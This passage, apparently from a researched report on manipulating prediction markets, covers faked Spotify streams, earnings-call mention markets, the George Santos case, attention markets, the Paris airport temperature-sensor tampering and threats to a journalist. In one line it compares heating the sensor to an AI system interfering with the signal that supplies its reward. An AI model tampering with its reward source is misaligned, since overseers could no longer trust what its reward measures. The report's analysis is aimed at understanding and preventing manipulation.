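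Waiting alone might not have been enough. If Spotify never revises its daily charts, no corrected chart would have appeared however long Kalshi waited. Under the 2024 terms, the 10 a.m. figure would also have remained the official value unless a review allowed Kalshi to set it aside. Kalshi needed to ask Spotify whether the chart was sound before paying, because, as DeNault correctly said, only Spotify could verify the numbers. It also needed a rule for what to do if the chart wasn't sound.

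Kalshi can fairly say that it applied the contract as written, since the contract paid on Spotify's published chart and "Earrings" was first on it. But most traders presumably took the chart as a record of what people were listening to. In that sense this was source tampering, because the false streams changed the chart without changing what people listened to. The settled result is still "yes", so an AI forecaster trained on Kalshi's outcomes would learn from it as though Todd had really won.

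The law may treat real and false listening differently. Ashley Ebersole, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, told Benzinga that faking the streams probably broke the Commodity Exchange Act's ban on false reports that affect commodity prices. Ebersole said that paying real people to play a song on their own accounts would be "a gray area" because the activity would be real. Paying listeners would be outcome manipulation, and Spotify might find it much harder to detect than bots.

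### What the companies and regulators did next

Spotify told Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo from their sites and make clear that it was not their partner. A source at the company also told *The Hollywood Reporter* that Spotify would add checks to its charts before publishing them, according to Music Business Worldwide. The checks are the more useful change, because a false stream caught before publication can't affect the contract's result. How well they work will depend on how much Spotify can detect in a few hours, but its investigation of "Earrings" took about a day after the chart came out.

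Kalshi said in early July that it was in touch with Spotify and "actively investigating". It had introduced risk scores for markets vulnerable to manipulation three weeks before the jump. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) said Kalshi would probably repay the traders who had lost. Davies wrote in late July that it had not repaid them. By then Kalshi had stopped listing new Spotify contracts, though people were still trading the July one.

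Kalshi sometimes enforces its ban on trading by people who can influence the result. In August it permanently suspended the former congressman George Santos and imposed a penalty of $71,356 for trading on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, according to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). Santos was an easy suspect because the contract was about his own attendance. Anyone with access to a bot service could have bought the "Earrings" streams, so Kalshi would have to connect a trader to the bots before applying the same rule.

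No public finding has made that connection, and no authority is known to have charged anyone over the streams. In March, before the case, the CFTC had warned that contracts like these could give traders a reason to manipulate the data behind them. *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (Allyn, 2026) reported that the manipulation inquiry federal officials opened that August concerned contracts on what public speakers would say.

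## Contracts on what people say and post

When a contract pays on whether someone says a particular word, the speaker can change the result in a few seconds, for free. By comparison, putting "Earrings" at the top of Spotify's chart took about half a million false streams.

On 30 October 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held a call with analysts about its quarterly results. The chief financial officer answered the last question, which was about competition. Moments before the call ended, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been "tracking the prediction market about what Coinbase will say" and wanted to add "the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3", according to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

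### What the stunt changed

Kalshi's contracts on which words would come up on the call had drawn just over $80,000 in trading and Polymarket's less than $4,000, according to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes the five words as part of "an $84,000 betting market". Armstrong's sentence probably decided much less than that amount, because trading volume includes every resale of a contract, and any word that had already come up on the call would have paid out anyway.

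The next morning Armstrong called it fun and said it "happened spontaneously when someone on our team dropped a link in the chat". Coinbase described the remark as lighthearted and said its internal controls bar employees from betting on markets about the company. DL News reported that it was unclear whether Armstrong or anyone else at Coinbase had placed a bet.

Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune* that some people worried about the ethics, while others found the episode absurd and funny. Winning bettors were delighted, and one thanked Armstrong for "the gift at the end of the call". Those who treat it as a joke can point out that the sums were small, that he did it in the open, and that nobody has shown that he profited. Even the full $84,000 would have meant little to the head of a company worth about $90 billion.

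But the winners' money came from the people who had bet against those words. They had presumably judged that the executives would not discuss subjects such as staking, a way of earning income on cryptocurrency. They could have been right and still lost, because Armstrong said the word without discussing the subject. He was open about the joke, but he announced it and carried it out in the same sentence, so they had no time to react.

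The stunt also shows a limit of the profit condition. A rule or penalty that makes a push unprofitable will deter someone who wants money, but not someone who has placed no bet and is doing it for fun.

### Why one speaker is enough

Traders call these contracts mention markets. They cover speeches, broadcasts and earnings calls, and traders often spend hours studying how a person talks, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). That research can produce a good forecast as long as the speaker ignores the market.

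A speaker who holds contracts and adds a word to make them pay commits outcome manipulation, because the contracts are on what the speaker says. Adding the word costs nothing apart from any expected penalty. Without a penalty, the profit condition *n*(*q* − *a*) > *C* reduces to *q* > *a*, so a speaker who is certain to say the word gains on every contract bought below $1.

Waiting makes the scheme more profitable. As a call nears its end without the word, "yes" contracts get cheaper, just as contracts on unlikely artists do at the end of the month. At 3 cents each, $300 would buy 10,000 contracts if enough people were selling, and they would pay $10,000 once the speaker said the word. Making "no" win is harder, because the speaker has to avoid the word throughout the call and the contract may also count what other people say.

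Someone other than the speaker can also arrange the result. An analyst could use the word in a question and hope the executive repeats it. According to Armstrong, a colleague posted a link to the market, and that was enough to prompt him. There is no evidence that the colleague had a bet, but a colleague with one could have done the same.

CFTC staff call this manipulation by proxy. In an advisory of 22 September 2026, they told exchanges that they would presume mention markets to be susceptible to manipulation (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*). Exchanges can still list these contracts but must show that they have adequate safeguards. Staff will consider whether the speaker has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation, whether others could pressure the speaker, whether the public can verify what happened, and whether the exchange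 has surveillance and position limits suited to the contract.

What was said on an earnings call is easy to verify, since there is a recording and usually a transcript, but the call does less well on the other tests. A chief executive has duties to shareholders, but they don't obviously protect strangers who have bet on which words the executive will say. A link in a chat window was also enough outside pressure to influence the call.

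People near the speaker may also know the words in advance. In July 2026, regulators revealed that President Trump's longtime teleprompter operator had profited from Kalshi bets on what the president would say, Allyn reported. Kalshi's surveillance had flagged the well-timed bets. This was a case of inside knowledge. The reporting does not suggest that the operator changed a speech, though someone who handles a script may have the opportunity to do so.

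Kalshi bases its risk scores partly on whether the result depends on "a decision by a single individual or opaque group with broad discretion", according to The Washington Times (2026). By August Kalshi had removed mention markets on sports broadcasts but kept those on earnings calls, political events and television news. In November, at the CFTC's request, it paused those on Trump's words.

Kalshi's main reason for keeping mention markets seems to be commercial. A former employee told Allyn that Luana Lopes Lara, a Kalshi co-founder, saw them as a way to attract people who don't come for sports. That may well work, but it doesn't address any objection from people who bet "no" on the Coinbase call.

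A careless remark can also decide a contract that is not about words. During the 2026 World Cup final, a Fox sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, and several news organisations then reported that Pitt was there. Some of those organisations were resolution sources for Kalshi's contract on who would attend, so Kalshi paid the people who had bet on Pitt. Those who had correctly bet that he would be absent lost a total of $287,866. Causing the false reports on purpose would have been source tampering, but nobody is known to have done so.

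### George Santos's posts

The clearest documented case of a person trading on their own conduct involves George Santos's posts on X. Kalshi suspended him after a CFTC settlement on 31 July 2026, the regulator's first enforcement action for manipulation in a prediction market. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

On 12 February, twelve days before the State of the Union address, Santos began buying "yes" contracts on his own attendance. On 22 February he asked his followers whether he should wear a serious suit or "a bedazzled one". The price of "yes" rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.

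The next day he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after that, he started buying "no". On the day of the speech he wrote that watching it from an airport television "was not part of the plan". The price of "no" jumped, and he sold again.

Santos manipulated the price and took his profits before the contract settled, so he never needed a particular result. In the experiments on price manipulation, better-informed traders could profit by correcting a false price. But nobody knew better than Santos whether he would go, and his posts moved the market because other traders knew that.

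The CFTC charged Santos with manipulation and not insider trading because, according to Akin Gump, his travel plans were his own. Insider-trading cases in prediction markets have accused people of misusing information that belonged to someone else, such as an employer. A Santos staff member who traded on the same plans could have faced an insider-trading charge.

He gave up $17,569.98 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Suppose a trader expects the same financial terms and doesn't care about the ban. If *r* is the chance of being caught, the scheme makes money on average when

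17,570(1 − *r*) > 17,500*r*,

which is true for any *r* below about one-half. Penalties of this size therefore deter people only if enforcement is fairly reliable. Kalshi's additional penalty of $71,356 changes the sum a good deal.

Kalshi's rule is much broader than the law. It bars anyone who has any influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence", whether or not they use it. Kalshi has applied it to candidates who bet on their own campaigns. In May 2025, social media videos appeared to show one of them making the trades, and Kalshi's compliance team contacted him the same day, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). He paid $2,246.36, of which $246.36 was profit, and Kalshi suspended him for five years.

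### Betting on attention

Early in 2026, Polymarket and Kaito, a company that measures what people discuss online, announced "attention markets". Some would pay out based on mindshare, Kaito's term for how much people are discussing something, and others based on sentiment, meaning whether the discussion is positive or negative. Kaito gathers the data from X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to *Polymarket and Kaito Roll Out Attention Markets for ‘Mindshare’ Trading* (Miguel, 2026).

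The companies defend the contracts by arguing that attention is worth measuring in its own right. Yu Hu, Kaito's chief executive, said that as information becomes abundant, "attention becomes the scarce resource" (quoted in The Defiant's *Kaito and Polymarket Unveil 'Attention Markets'*, 2026). Miguel adds that attention can move cryptocurrency prices, so a market that forecast attention well might be useful to traders.

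One of the first contracts was on Polymarket's own mindshare. It paid if that share reached a stated level on any day between 20 November 2025 and 31 March 2026, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's contracts. The only resolution source was a page on Kaito's website, which gives the share as a percentage to two decimal places. The rules use 66.56 percent as an example, which suggests that Kaito compares Polymarket only with other prediction markets.

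Kaito calculates mindshare with its own models, and Miguel asks what exactly counts and who decides if people dispute the number. A simplified version still shows how a push would work. Suppose mindshare were just the fraction of posts about prediction markets that mention Polymarket. If *A* of the day's *T* posts mention it, then *k* extra posts raise the share to (*A* + *k*)/(*T* + *k*). Reaching a target share *s* therefore takes

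*k* = (*sT* − *A*)/(1 − *s*)

extra posts. With 6,000 mentions in 10,000 posts, Polymarket has 60 percent. Getting to 65 percent would take about 1,430 more posts. Software could produce that many cheaply, although Kaito might filter them out or give little weight to accounts that nobody reads.

People can affect the number without software, because talking about the bet also means talking about Polymarket. Someone who posts "Polymarket will never reach 65 percent" adds to *A* just as much as someone who predicts that it will. A "no" bettor who wanted to lower the share would have to talk about Kalshi instead. Polymarket itself could raise the share with an advertising campaign or an announcement, and it would have ordinary business reasons to do so, like a film studio that doubles its marketing.

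The contract's condition also had to be met on only one of 132 days, much as the Spotify contract's had to be met on only one day in June. But a figure became final only after Kaito published the next day's value, which left a little time for corrections.

Miguel reports that trading in the contract had passed $1.3 million by 11 February. Struct records $636,000 from 1,493 traders, apparently for one of several target levels. In the last recorded trades at that level, "no" cost 99.9 cents, so any attempt to push the share past the target seems to have failed. Shortly before, one trader had bought about 1,540 "yes" contracts for $20. A well-timed viral post could have made them worth $1,540, but there is no evidence that anybody tried.

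Miguel raises two further problems. People can buy engagement, such as bots and coordinated influencer campaigns, and this is already common online without any betting. A social network can also change its rules, restrict access to its data or remove large accounts, which could move the measured share even if people's interest had not changed.

Unlike Spotify, Kaito is a partner in the product and plans to offer the markets on its own platform, so it should be quicker to share evidence of bots with Polymarket. But the partnership also gives the company that calculates the result a commercial interest in the betting, and outsiders would find it hard to check a disputed figure.

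### Post counts and video views

Polymarket has also listed contracts on how many times Elon Musk will post on X in a given week, with a separate contract for each range of numbers. Musk controls the count almost completely, though other users can try to provoke him into posting. If he has posted 279 times and one range ends at 279, one more post moves the payout to the holders of the next range.

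Video views fall between this and the Spotify chart, because the creator chooses the title, publication time and advertising, while outsiders can buy false views, much as somebody produced false streams for "Earrings". However, the documented cases involving online content and rankings mostly concern what traders knew, and two of them did not depend on showing that the trader had changed the result. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Flags Insider Risks in Prediction Markets as Kalshi Sanctions Two Traders* reported that Kalshi penalised an editor who had traded on contracts about the YouTube channel that employed him. In the other case, US authorities have accused a Google engineer of using internal data to bet on the company's annual search rankings.

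### When two people share control

Armstrong could settle the Coinbase contracts alone. Chakraborty and Das ask what happens when two people share control of the result and either may trade. For example, a film might have only two reviews. Each review counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative, and the contract pays the average, which is $0, 50 cents or $1.

The critics are called Alice and Bob. Each has a private opinion of the film, modeled as a signal of 1 or 0. The price starts at 50 cents. Alice trades first and moves it to *p*. Bob then stays out with probability π and otherwise trades. Afterward, both publish their verdicts at the same time. If Bob has not traded, he reports his real opinion. A critic who trades tries only to make as much money as possible.

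They trade with an automated market maker that uses the quadratic scoring rule, which pays people for bringing the price closer to the result. To put it in dollars, suppose that someone who moves the price from *p* to *p*′ receives

$1,600 × [(*v* − *p*)² − (*v* − *p*′)²],

where *v* is the final payout. A trader who moves the price away from the result gets a negative amount and has to pay.

Say Alice has raised the price above 50 cents. She now earns more if the payout is high, so she will publish a positive review whatever Bob does. Bob can work this out, which leaves him with two sensible plans:

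- He can publish a positive review, which makes the payout $1, and raise the price to $1. This earns him $1,600 × (1 − *p*)².
- He can publish a negative review, which makes the payout 50 cents, and push the price back to 50 cents. This earns him $1,600 × (*p* − ½)².

The first plan pays more as long as *p* is below 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the two plans pay the same, and Bob is assumed to join Alice. Above 0.75, he earns more by opposing her. At 80 cents, for instance, joining her would earn him $64 and opposing her would earn him $144, all of it at her expense. If Alice lowers the price instead, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.25. Other scoring rules have slightly different thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8 for the logarithmic rule.

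So 75 cents is the highest price at which Alice can count on Bob's help. If he trades, she makes $300 and he makes $100. They never have to speak, because he can learn everything he needs to know from her trade. Whoever funds the market maker pays the $400.

Alice has another option, which is to set the price at her honest estimate of the payout. Which one she prefers depends on how likely Bob is to trade. Let *q*₀ be her estimate of the chance that Bob privately dislikes the film, and suppose it is 0.25. If she sets the price at 75 cents, she earns $300 when Bob trades. When he stays away, he publishes his real opinion, which is positive three times in four, and she earns $200 on average. Her expected profit is therefore

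300(1 − π) + 200π = 300 − 100π.

Her honest estimate has to allow for Bob's response. It will be above 75 cents, so if he trades he will turn against her and the payout will be 50 cents. If he stays away, the average payout is 87.5 cents. The estimate is (1 + 0.75π)/2, and setting the price there earns her an average of 225π². The two profits are equal when

225π² = 300 − 100π,

which gives π ≈ 0.954. Alice chooses the honest price only if the chance that Bob will trade is below about 4.6 percent.

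Below that level, an observer who knows π can work out her belief from her price. If π is 0.96, for example, she sets the price at 86 cents, which shows that she thinks Bob probably likes the film. Above that level, she sets it at 75 cents whether she thinks the chance that he likes the film is 60 percent or 90 percent, so an observer learns only that she thinks it is more than half.

Once Bob has traded, his review doesn't show whether he liked the film. At 75 cents he praises it even if he disliked it, and at 86 cents he pans it even if he loved it. Either way, the final price matches the payout exactly.

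The model is deliberately a bad case, with only two people, who know each other's incentives perfectly and can lie without penalty. A real critic who panned a film to win $144 would risk their career. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's company markets, by contrast, influencing the result takes effort and each trader is too small to move the price, so nobody can use a trade to recruit a partner. Large groups where influence takes real effort or risk are probably more like those markets, while a small committee whose members can vote either way without penalty is more like Alice and Bob.

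Chakraborty and Das also allow the two votes to have different weights. If Alice's vote alone decides the outcome, she moves the price straight to $1, votes 1 and keeps the full $400. Armstrong could have done the same on a small scale if he had been betting.

In markets where control is shared, the threshold means that a trading ban can usually work and still leave the price unchanged. Suppose a ban keeps Bob out of the market nine times in ten. The remaining 10 percent chance that he will trade is more than twice the level at which Alice becomes honest, so if she can evade the ban herself, she will still set the price at 75 cents.

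## The Paris temperature contract and a single airport sensor

A temperature contract pays out on the reading of a thermometer, which a trader could warm much more easily than a whole city. In April 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle, Paris's main airport, twice recorded a sudden evening rise in temperature that no neighbouring station picked up. Several people who had bet on unlikely temperatures on Polymarket won thousands of dollars. The French weather service, Météo-France, suspects tampering, but nobody has publicly established who did it or how.

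Gamblers have interfered with weather records before. The historian Jamie Pietruska, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, cites an 1871 newspaper report of speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures printed in newspapers. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspaper offices, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures.

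### What the contract paid on

Polymarket lists a set of contracts on each day's high temperature in Paris, and exactly one of them pays $1. The set for 7 August 2026, preserved in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?*, had eleven contracts: "23°C or below", one for each degree from 24°C to 32°C, and "33°C or higher".

In April the contracts used the highest temperature recorded at the Charles de Gaulle station, as published by Weather Underground. Under the rules for 16 April, reproduced by Struct, the temperature is in whole degrees and revisions made after the day's data are final do not count. Weather Underground republishes the station's readings rather than taking its own, so a false reading at the sensor would carry through to the payout unless somebody caught it first.

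### The two evenings

On 6 April the temperature averaged about 18°C all afternoon. At around 7 p.m. the reading suddenly rose to 22°C and then dropped back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Mealha (2026) reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that the 4-degree rise took twelve minutes. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the rise and alerted Météo-France.

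On 15 April, the station reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to cool as usual. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the reading then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, and that humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Heated air would produce both changes, though the readings don't show what heated it. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so a 5-degree rise without added moisture cuts relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 percent to 44.

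A real change in the weather should have registered at nearby stations too, but Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that none of them recorded the 15 April spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that both jumps were "absent from every neighbouring observation" (*Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*).

A faulty sensor could also produce an isolated jump, so the neighbouring stations cannot settle the question alone. Météo-France's inspection is better evidence because its technicians examined the station as well as the data. The agency said its complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but it has not said what those findings were.

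### The bets

The best-known bet came from the account xX25Xx. It staked $119 on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Some outlets say it was a bet on a high of 22°C, but Insurance Journal, citing Polymarket's data, describes a profit of more than $21,000 from a bet that the high would *not* be 18°C, which fits NPR's report better.

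The total payout of $21,517 implies an average price of about 0.55 cents a contract. Traders were therefore more than 99 percent sure that the published high would be 18°C, even though the station had reached 18.8°C. The people on the other side had put up $21,398 for a chance to earn $119, the same kind of bet Caleb Davies made on the Spotify chart.

A bet against 18°C would also suit someone who planned to heat the sensor, because any higher whole-degree reading would win. A bet on 22°C would require much more precise heating. Another account, Jiuzhou, won that bet, turning $500 into more than $3,000, which implies an average price of about 16 cents or less. Jiuzhou may have bought earlier in the day, when 22°C still seemed possible, or after the reading had begun to climb.

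Reports differ on the winning temperature and the sums won on 6 April. DL News reports that an account called Hoaqin won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 on a high of 21°C, and another $2,200 by betting against 18°C. Kennedy and colleagues describe a $14,000 win on 22°C, and Mealha reports a profit of almost €30,000 that day.

Suppose a bettor did arrange the second jump, and that equipment, travel and the expected penalty came to $5,000. With 21,517 contracts bought for $119, the plan would still make money on average if its chance of success were above about 24 percent.

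But winning a long shot is not evidence of tampering, since somebody holds the winning contracts after any surprising result. Other details of the bets are more suspicious. Hoaqin's account was less than 30 days old. xX25Xx's winning bet was 20 times the account's usual size, and the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Bets on the two days' contracts also totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual for Paris. The high volume is weaker evidence, because a sudden jump in the temperature reading would itself make people trade.

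### The investigation

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with "an automated data processing system". On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to OFAC, the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. By early December 2026 the authorities had not announced an arrest, a charge or a confirmed method.

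Weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users online guessed that someone had heated the sensor with a hairdryer or a lighter, and the hairdryer appeared in many headlines. Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor's housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees, because weather stations are designed "to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference". This makes the guess plausible but doesn't confirm it. ANJ wrote that the sensors "may have been hacked", but neither that phrase nor the choice of a cybercrime unit shows that anyone broke in remotely. If somebody did heat the sensor, this was source tampering, similar to an AI system interfering with the signal that supplies its reward.

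Polymarket did not verify the identities of its French and European users, according to ANJ, so investigators may find it hard to link an account to a person.

On 16 July, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket. The legal ground was the promotion of illegal gambling, and ANJ had been concerned about the site since November 2024, but it also cited the weather bets as an example of apparent rigging. Polymarket was contesting the ban in August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026). The block makes it harder for people in France to bet, but someone abroad can still bet on the temperature in Paris and pay a person there to tamper with the sensor.

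### Why a daily maximum is easy to move

A day's maximum depends on a single moment. If the high so far is *M*, the current temperature is *T* and somebody heats the sensor by *h* degrees, the new maximum is whichever is larger:

*M* or *T* + *h*.

How long the heating lasts does not affect the day's high, as long as the station records the peak. On 15 April, the first 1.9 degrees of the rise brought the reading back to the afternoon high of 18.8°C, and the remaining 3.1 degrees raised the day's high to 21.9°C.

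A daily mean counts every minute equally. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so heating the sensor by *h* degrees for *d* minutes raises the mean by

*hd*/1,440.

On a day with a high of 18°C and a mean of 13°C, heating the sensor by 4 degrees for 12 minutes while it reads 18°C would raise the maximum to 22°C and the mean to 13.03°C. Raising the mean by one degree would take six hours with the same heat source, or 12 minutes of heating the sensor by 120 degrees.

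Using the day's maximum also exposes traders to upward manipulation for longer than to downward manipulation. Someone who wants a higher figure can heat the sensor at any time before midnight, whereas someone who wants a lower one has to keep it cool through all the warmest hours. By evening the day's high usually seems settled, so contracts on a higher figure are very cheap, like contracts on a word that hasn't been said near the end of an earnings call. But a trader who buys them still has several hours to heat the sensor and make them pay out.

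Using a mean would not remove the problem. If the contract rounds to whole degrees, a rise from 13.48°C to 13.51°C still changes who gets paid. If the mean is equally likely to fall anywhere within a degree, a shift of 0.033 degrees could change the result on about one day in 30. An attacker would have to wait for such a day, and could not be sure it had come until late in the evening.

The method of calculating the mean matters too. If a weather service averages 24 hourly readings, a short burst of heat timed to affect one of them counts as though it had lasted an hour, so a 4-degree rise adds 0.17 degrees to the mean. Some services instead use the midpoint between the day's maximum and minimum. A false 4-degree rise in the maximum then adds 2 degrees, which would defeat most of the purpose of using the mean.

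People often care about the hottest part of the day, so a contract on the mean might be less useful to them. One compromise is to settle on the highest average over any full hour. If the reading rose 5 degrees above 16.9°C for twelve minutes and then returned to normal, the hourly average would be 17.9°C. The warmest hour of that afternoon probably averaged more, so the jump on 15 April would probably not have changed the result. An attacker could still heat the sensor for an hour, but someone would be much more likely to notice. Some contracts on asset prices also use an average because it is harder to manipulate.

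### Who else uses the reading

The station at Charles de Gaulle mainly serves people with no interest in Polymarket. Pilots and air traffic controllers use its data for takeoffs and landings, to choose runways and to decide how far apart to keep aircraft, Hallali told Insurance Journal. Weather data also help crews calibrate altitude and fuel use.

Nobody has reported that either jump affected a flight. A falsely high temperature should generally make takeoff calculations more cautious, since engines and wings perform less well in warm air. A falsely low one would make them less cautious, and a bettor could have a reason to cause that too. Hallali warned in general terms that a mistake in the data "can be dangerous".

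False readings can also cost insurers or their customers money. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement reaches an agreed level, without requiring proof of a loss. A policy might compensate a business for each day above a certain temperature. A falsely high reading could then trigger a payment for heat that never came, so a policyholder could have the same motive as a trader to warm the sensor. Hallali watches the station closely because his company certifies such policies for clients there. That is how he noticed and reported the jumps, so the contract benefited from monitoring that someone else was paying for.

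### The move to Le Bourget

From 19 April, Polymarket settled its Paris contracts on the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* gives the first day's rules, which name the new station but still base the payout on the highest temperature recorded there. The earlier results stood, and Polymarket did not refund the losers, although Mealha notes that it had suspended settlement of other disputed bets.

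Moving the contract to Le Bourget four days after the second jump was a sensible emergency measure, because it ended the betting on a sensor that somebody had apparently reached. Le Bourget's sensor may be better guarded, but neither Polymarket nor Météo-France is known to have said so. Pilots use Le Bourget too, so the move also shifted the risk they face from one airport to another.

Under the August rules reproduced by Orrery, the contract still depended on one brief reading from one instrument. The rules did set a clear deadline for corrections, which count until Weather Underground publishes its first reading for the next day. If somebody heated the sensor at 7 p.m., Météo-France would have about five hours to notice and correct the figure. That might be long enough to catch an obvious error, but probably not to inspect the station.

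Using several stations would address the weakness more directly. If three stations read 18, 18 and 22°C, the median (the middle value) is 18°C. One false reading can't push the median outside the range of the other two, so an attacker who wanted a 4-degree rise would usually have to heat two sensors at different sites. Polymarket could also keep the single station but delay payment whenever its high is several degrees above those at nearby stations. Real local differences would sometimes cause a needless delay, but the check would have flagged both evenings in April.

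## Contracts settled by human judgement: a war map, a news report and a token vote

Meteorologists could compare the suspect thermometer with others nearby after the temperature jumps in Paris. But contracts on wars and politics often settle according to somebody's judgement of what happened, with no instrument to check. In three disputes on Polymarket between March 2025 and March 2026, bettors depended on the judgement of a mapmaker, a reporter and a group of anonymous token holders.

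### A false advance on the map of Ukraine

By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 contracts on the war in Ukraine, and people had bet almost $100 million on them, according to Meduza (2025). Many were resolved using an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington.

One contract asked whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, it paid if ISW's map showed any part of a particular intersection in red by the end of that day, New York time. Someone coloured the intersection red, although nothing suggested that Russian troops had reached it. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on a capture, and the red was then removed from the map. Ukraine was still fighting for the town when Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket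 payout* appeared.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed the edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) but did not mention the betting. It called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved", dated it to the night of 15–16 November and apologised. Staff removed the edit before they began the next day's work.

Reports disagree about when the false advance appeared on the map. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington), most of a day earlier than ISW's date. The error would then have stayed on the map through a full working day. If ISW's date is right, the edit must have come before midnight to meet the contract's deadline.

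ISW did not say who made the edit. On 18 November it removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired that person. ISW did not confirm a firing or an internal investigation, and there is no public evidence that whoever made the edit had placed a bet.

Anyone with access to the live map can make such an edit in moments, so the main deterrent is the risk of losing a job and a reputation. Some winners stood to make a profit of 33,000 percent, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents for a contract that pays $1. Suppose an editor values their job at $100,000 and is certain to lose it by making the edit. About 100,000 contracts would make up for the loss, and they would cost only $300 if enough people were selling at that price.

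ISW's staff caught the false advance at their next review, but by then Polymarket had paid. There is no report that it reversed the payout. The rules said that any later loss of the intersection would not count. This rule makes sense when a town changes hands, but it gave traders no clear way to reclaim their money when the map showed a capture that hadn't happened.

ISW now puts a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final, so an exchange could settle only on the final version. It could also compare rival maps. Polymarket's war contracts name a map by the Ukrainian group DeepState, but only as a backup if ISW's is unavailable, according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*.

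Traders have also questioned ISW's map of 29 October, which showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before another contract settled. DeepState's map did not show this advance. Careful mapmakers can disagree about a front line, so a difference between maps is a reason to delay payment but doesn't prove tampering.

### Threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forested area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that it had hit open ground and injured nobody. Traders had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. A missile intercepted by Israel did not count, even if it landed and caused damage, so people who had bet "no" wanted Fabian to write that only fragments had fallen.

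Fabian (2026) writes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that the requests were polite at first. An email that evening asked him to correct the story. He replied that, according to what he knew from the military, the object was a warhead, and that footage showed a far larger explosion than a fragment would cause. Another man wrote repeatedly over the next two days, claiming that the report was "causing a chain of errors".

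Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A journalist at another outlet also passed on an acquaintance's request that Fabian change the story. When confronted, the acquaintance admitted betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

Shortly after midnight on 15 March, a man who called himself Haim began threatening Fabian on WhatsApp. Haim gave details about Fabian's family and wrote that if the report cost his group $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you". Other messages promised Fabian money if he gave in. Fabian went to the police. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threats for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also published.

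Only Fabian and his editors could change the article, but anyone could put pressure on them, and sending messages costs almost nothing. The sums at stake would also have paid for a large bribe. If a group holds "no" contracts that will pay $900,000 if they win, a change to the article that raises their chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth $90,000 to them. Haim called the report an "attempt at influencing" the market, although the bettors wanted the article changed.

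Fabian refused to change his report, so there was no alteration to reverse. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer when the Times of Israel asked what it could do to prevent further threats. Fabian worried that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings, and a reporter who did would have no reason to tell anyone.

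Using several news reports would help only if they were independent. An Indian business site had already quoted Fabian's account, so a false correction could have spread in the same way. The forged screenshot could have misled other traders, or the people who decide Polymarket's disputes, without his cooperation.

### How UMA token holders decide a dispute

On its international exchange, Polymarket leaves disputed results to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. The process, as UMA describes it, has these steps:

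1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "yes", and puts up a bond.
2. During a challenge period, anyone can dispute the answer by putting up a bond too. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. If there is a dispute, token holders vote. Polymarket adds an extra stage, so that a vote takes place only after people have challenged two proposals.
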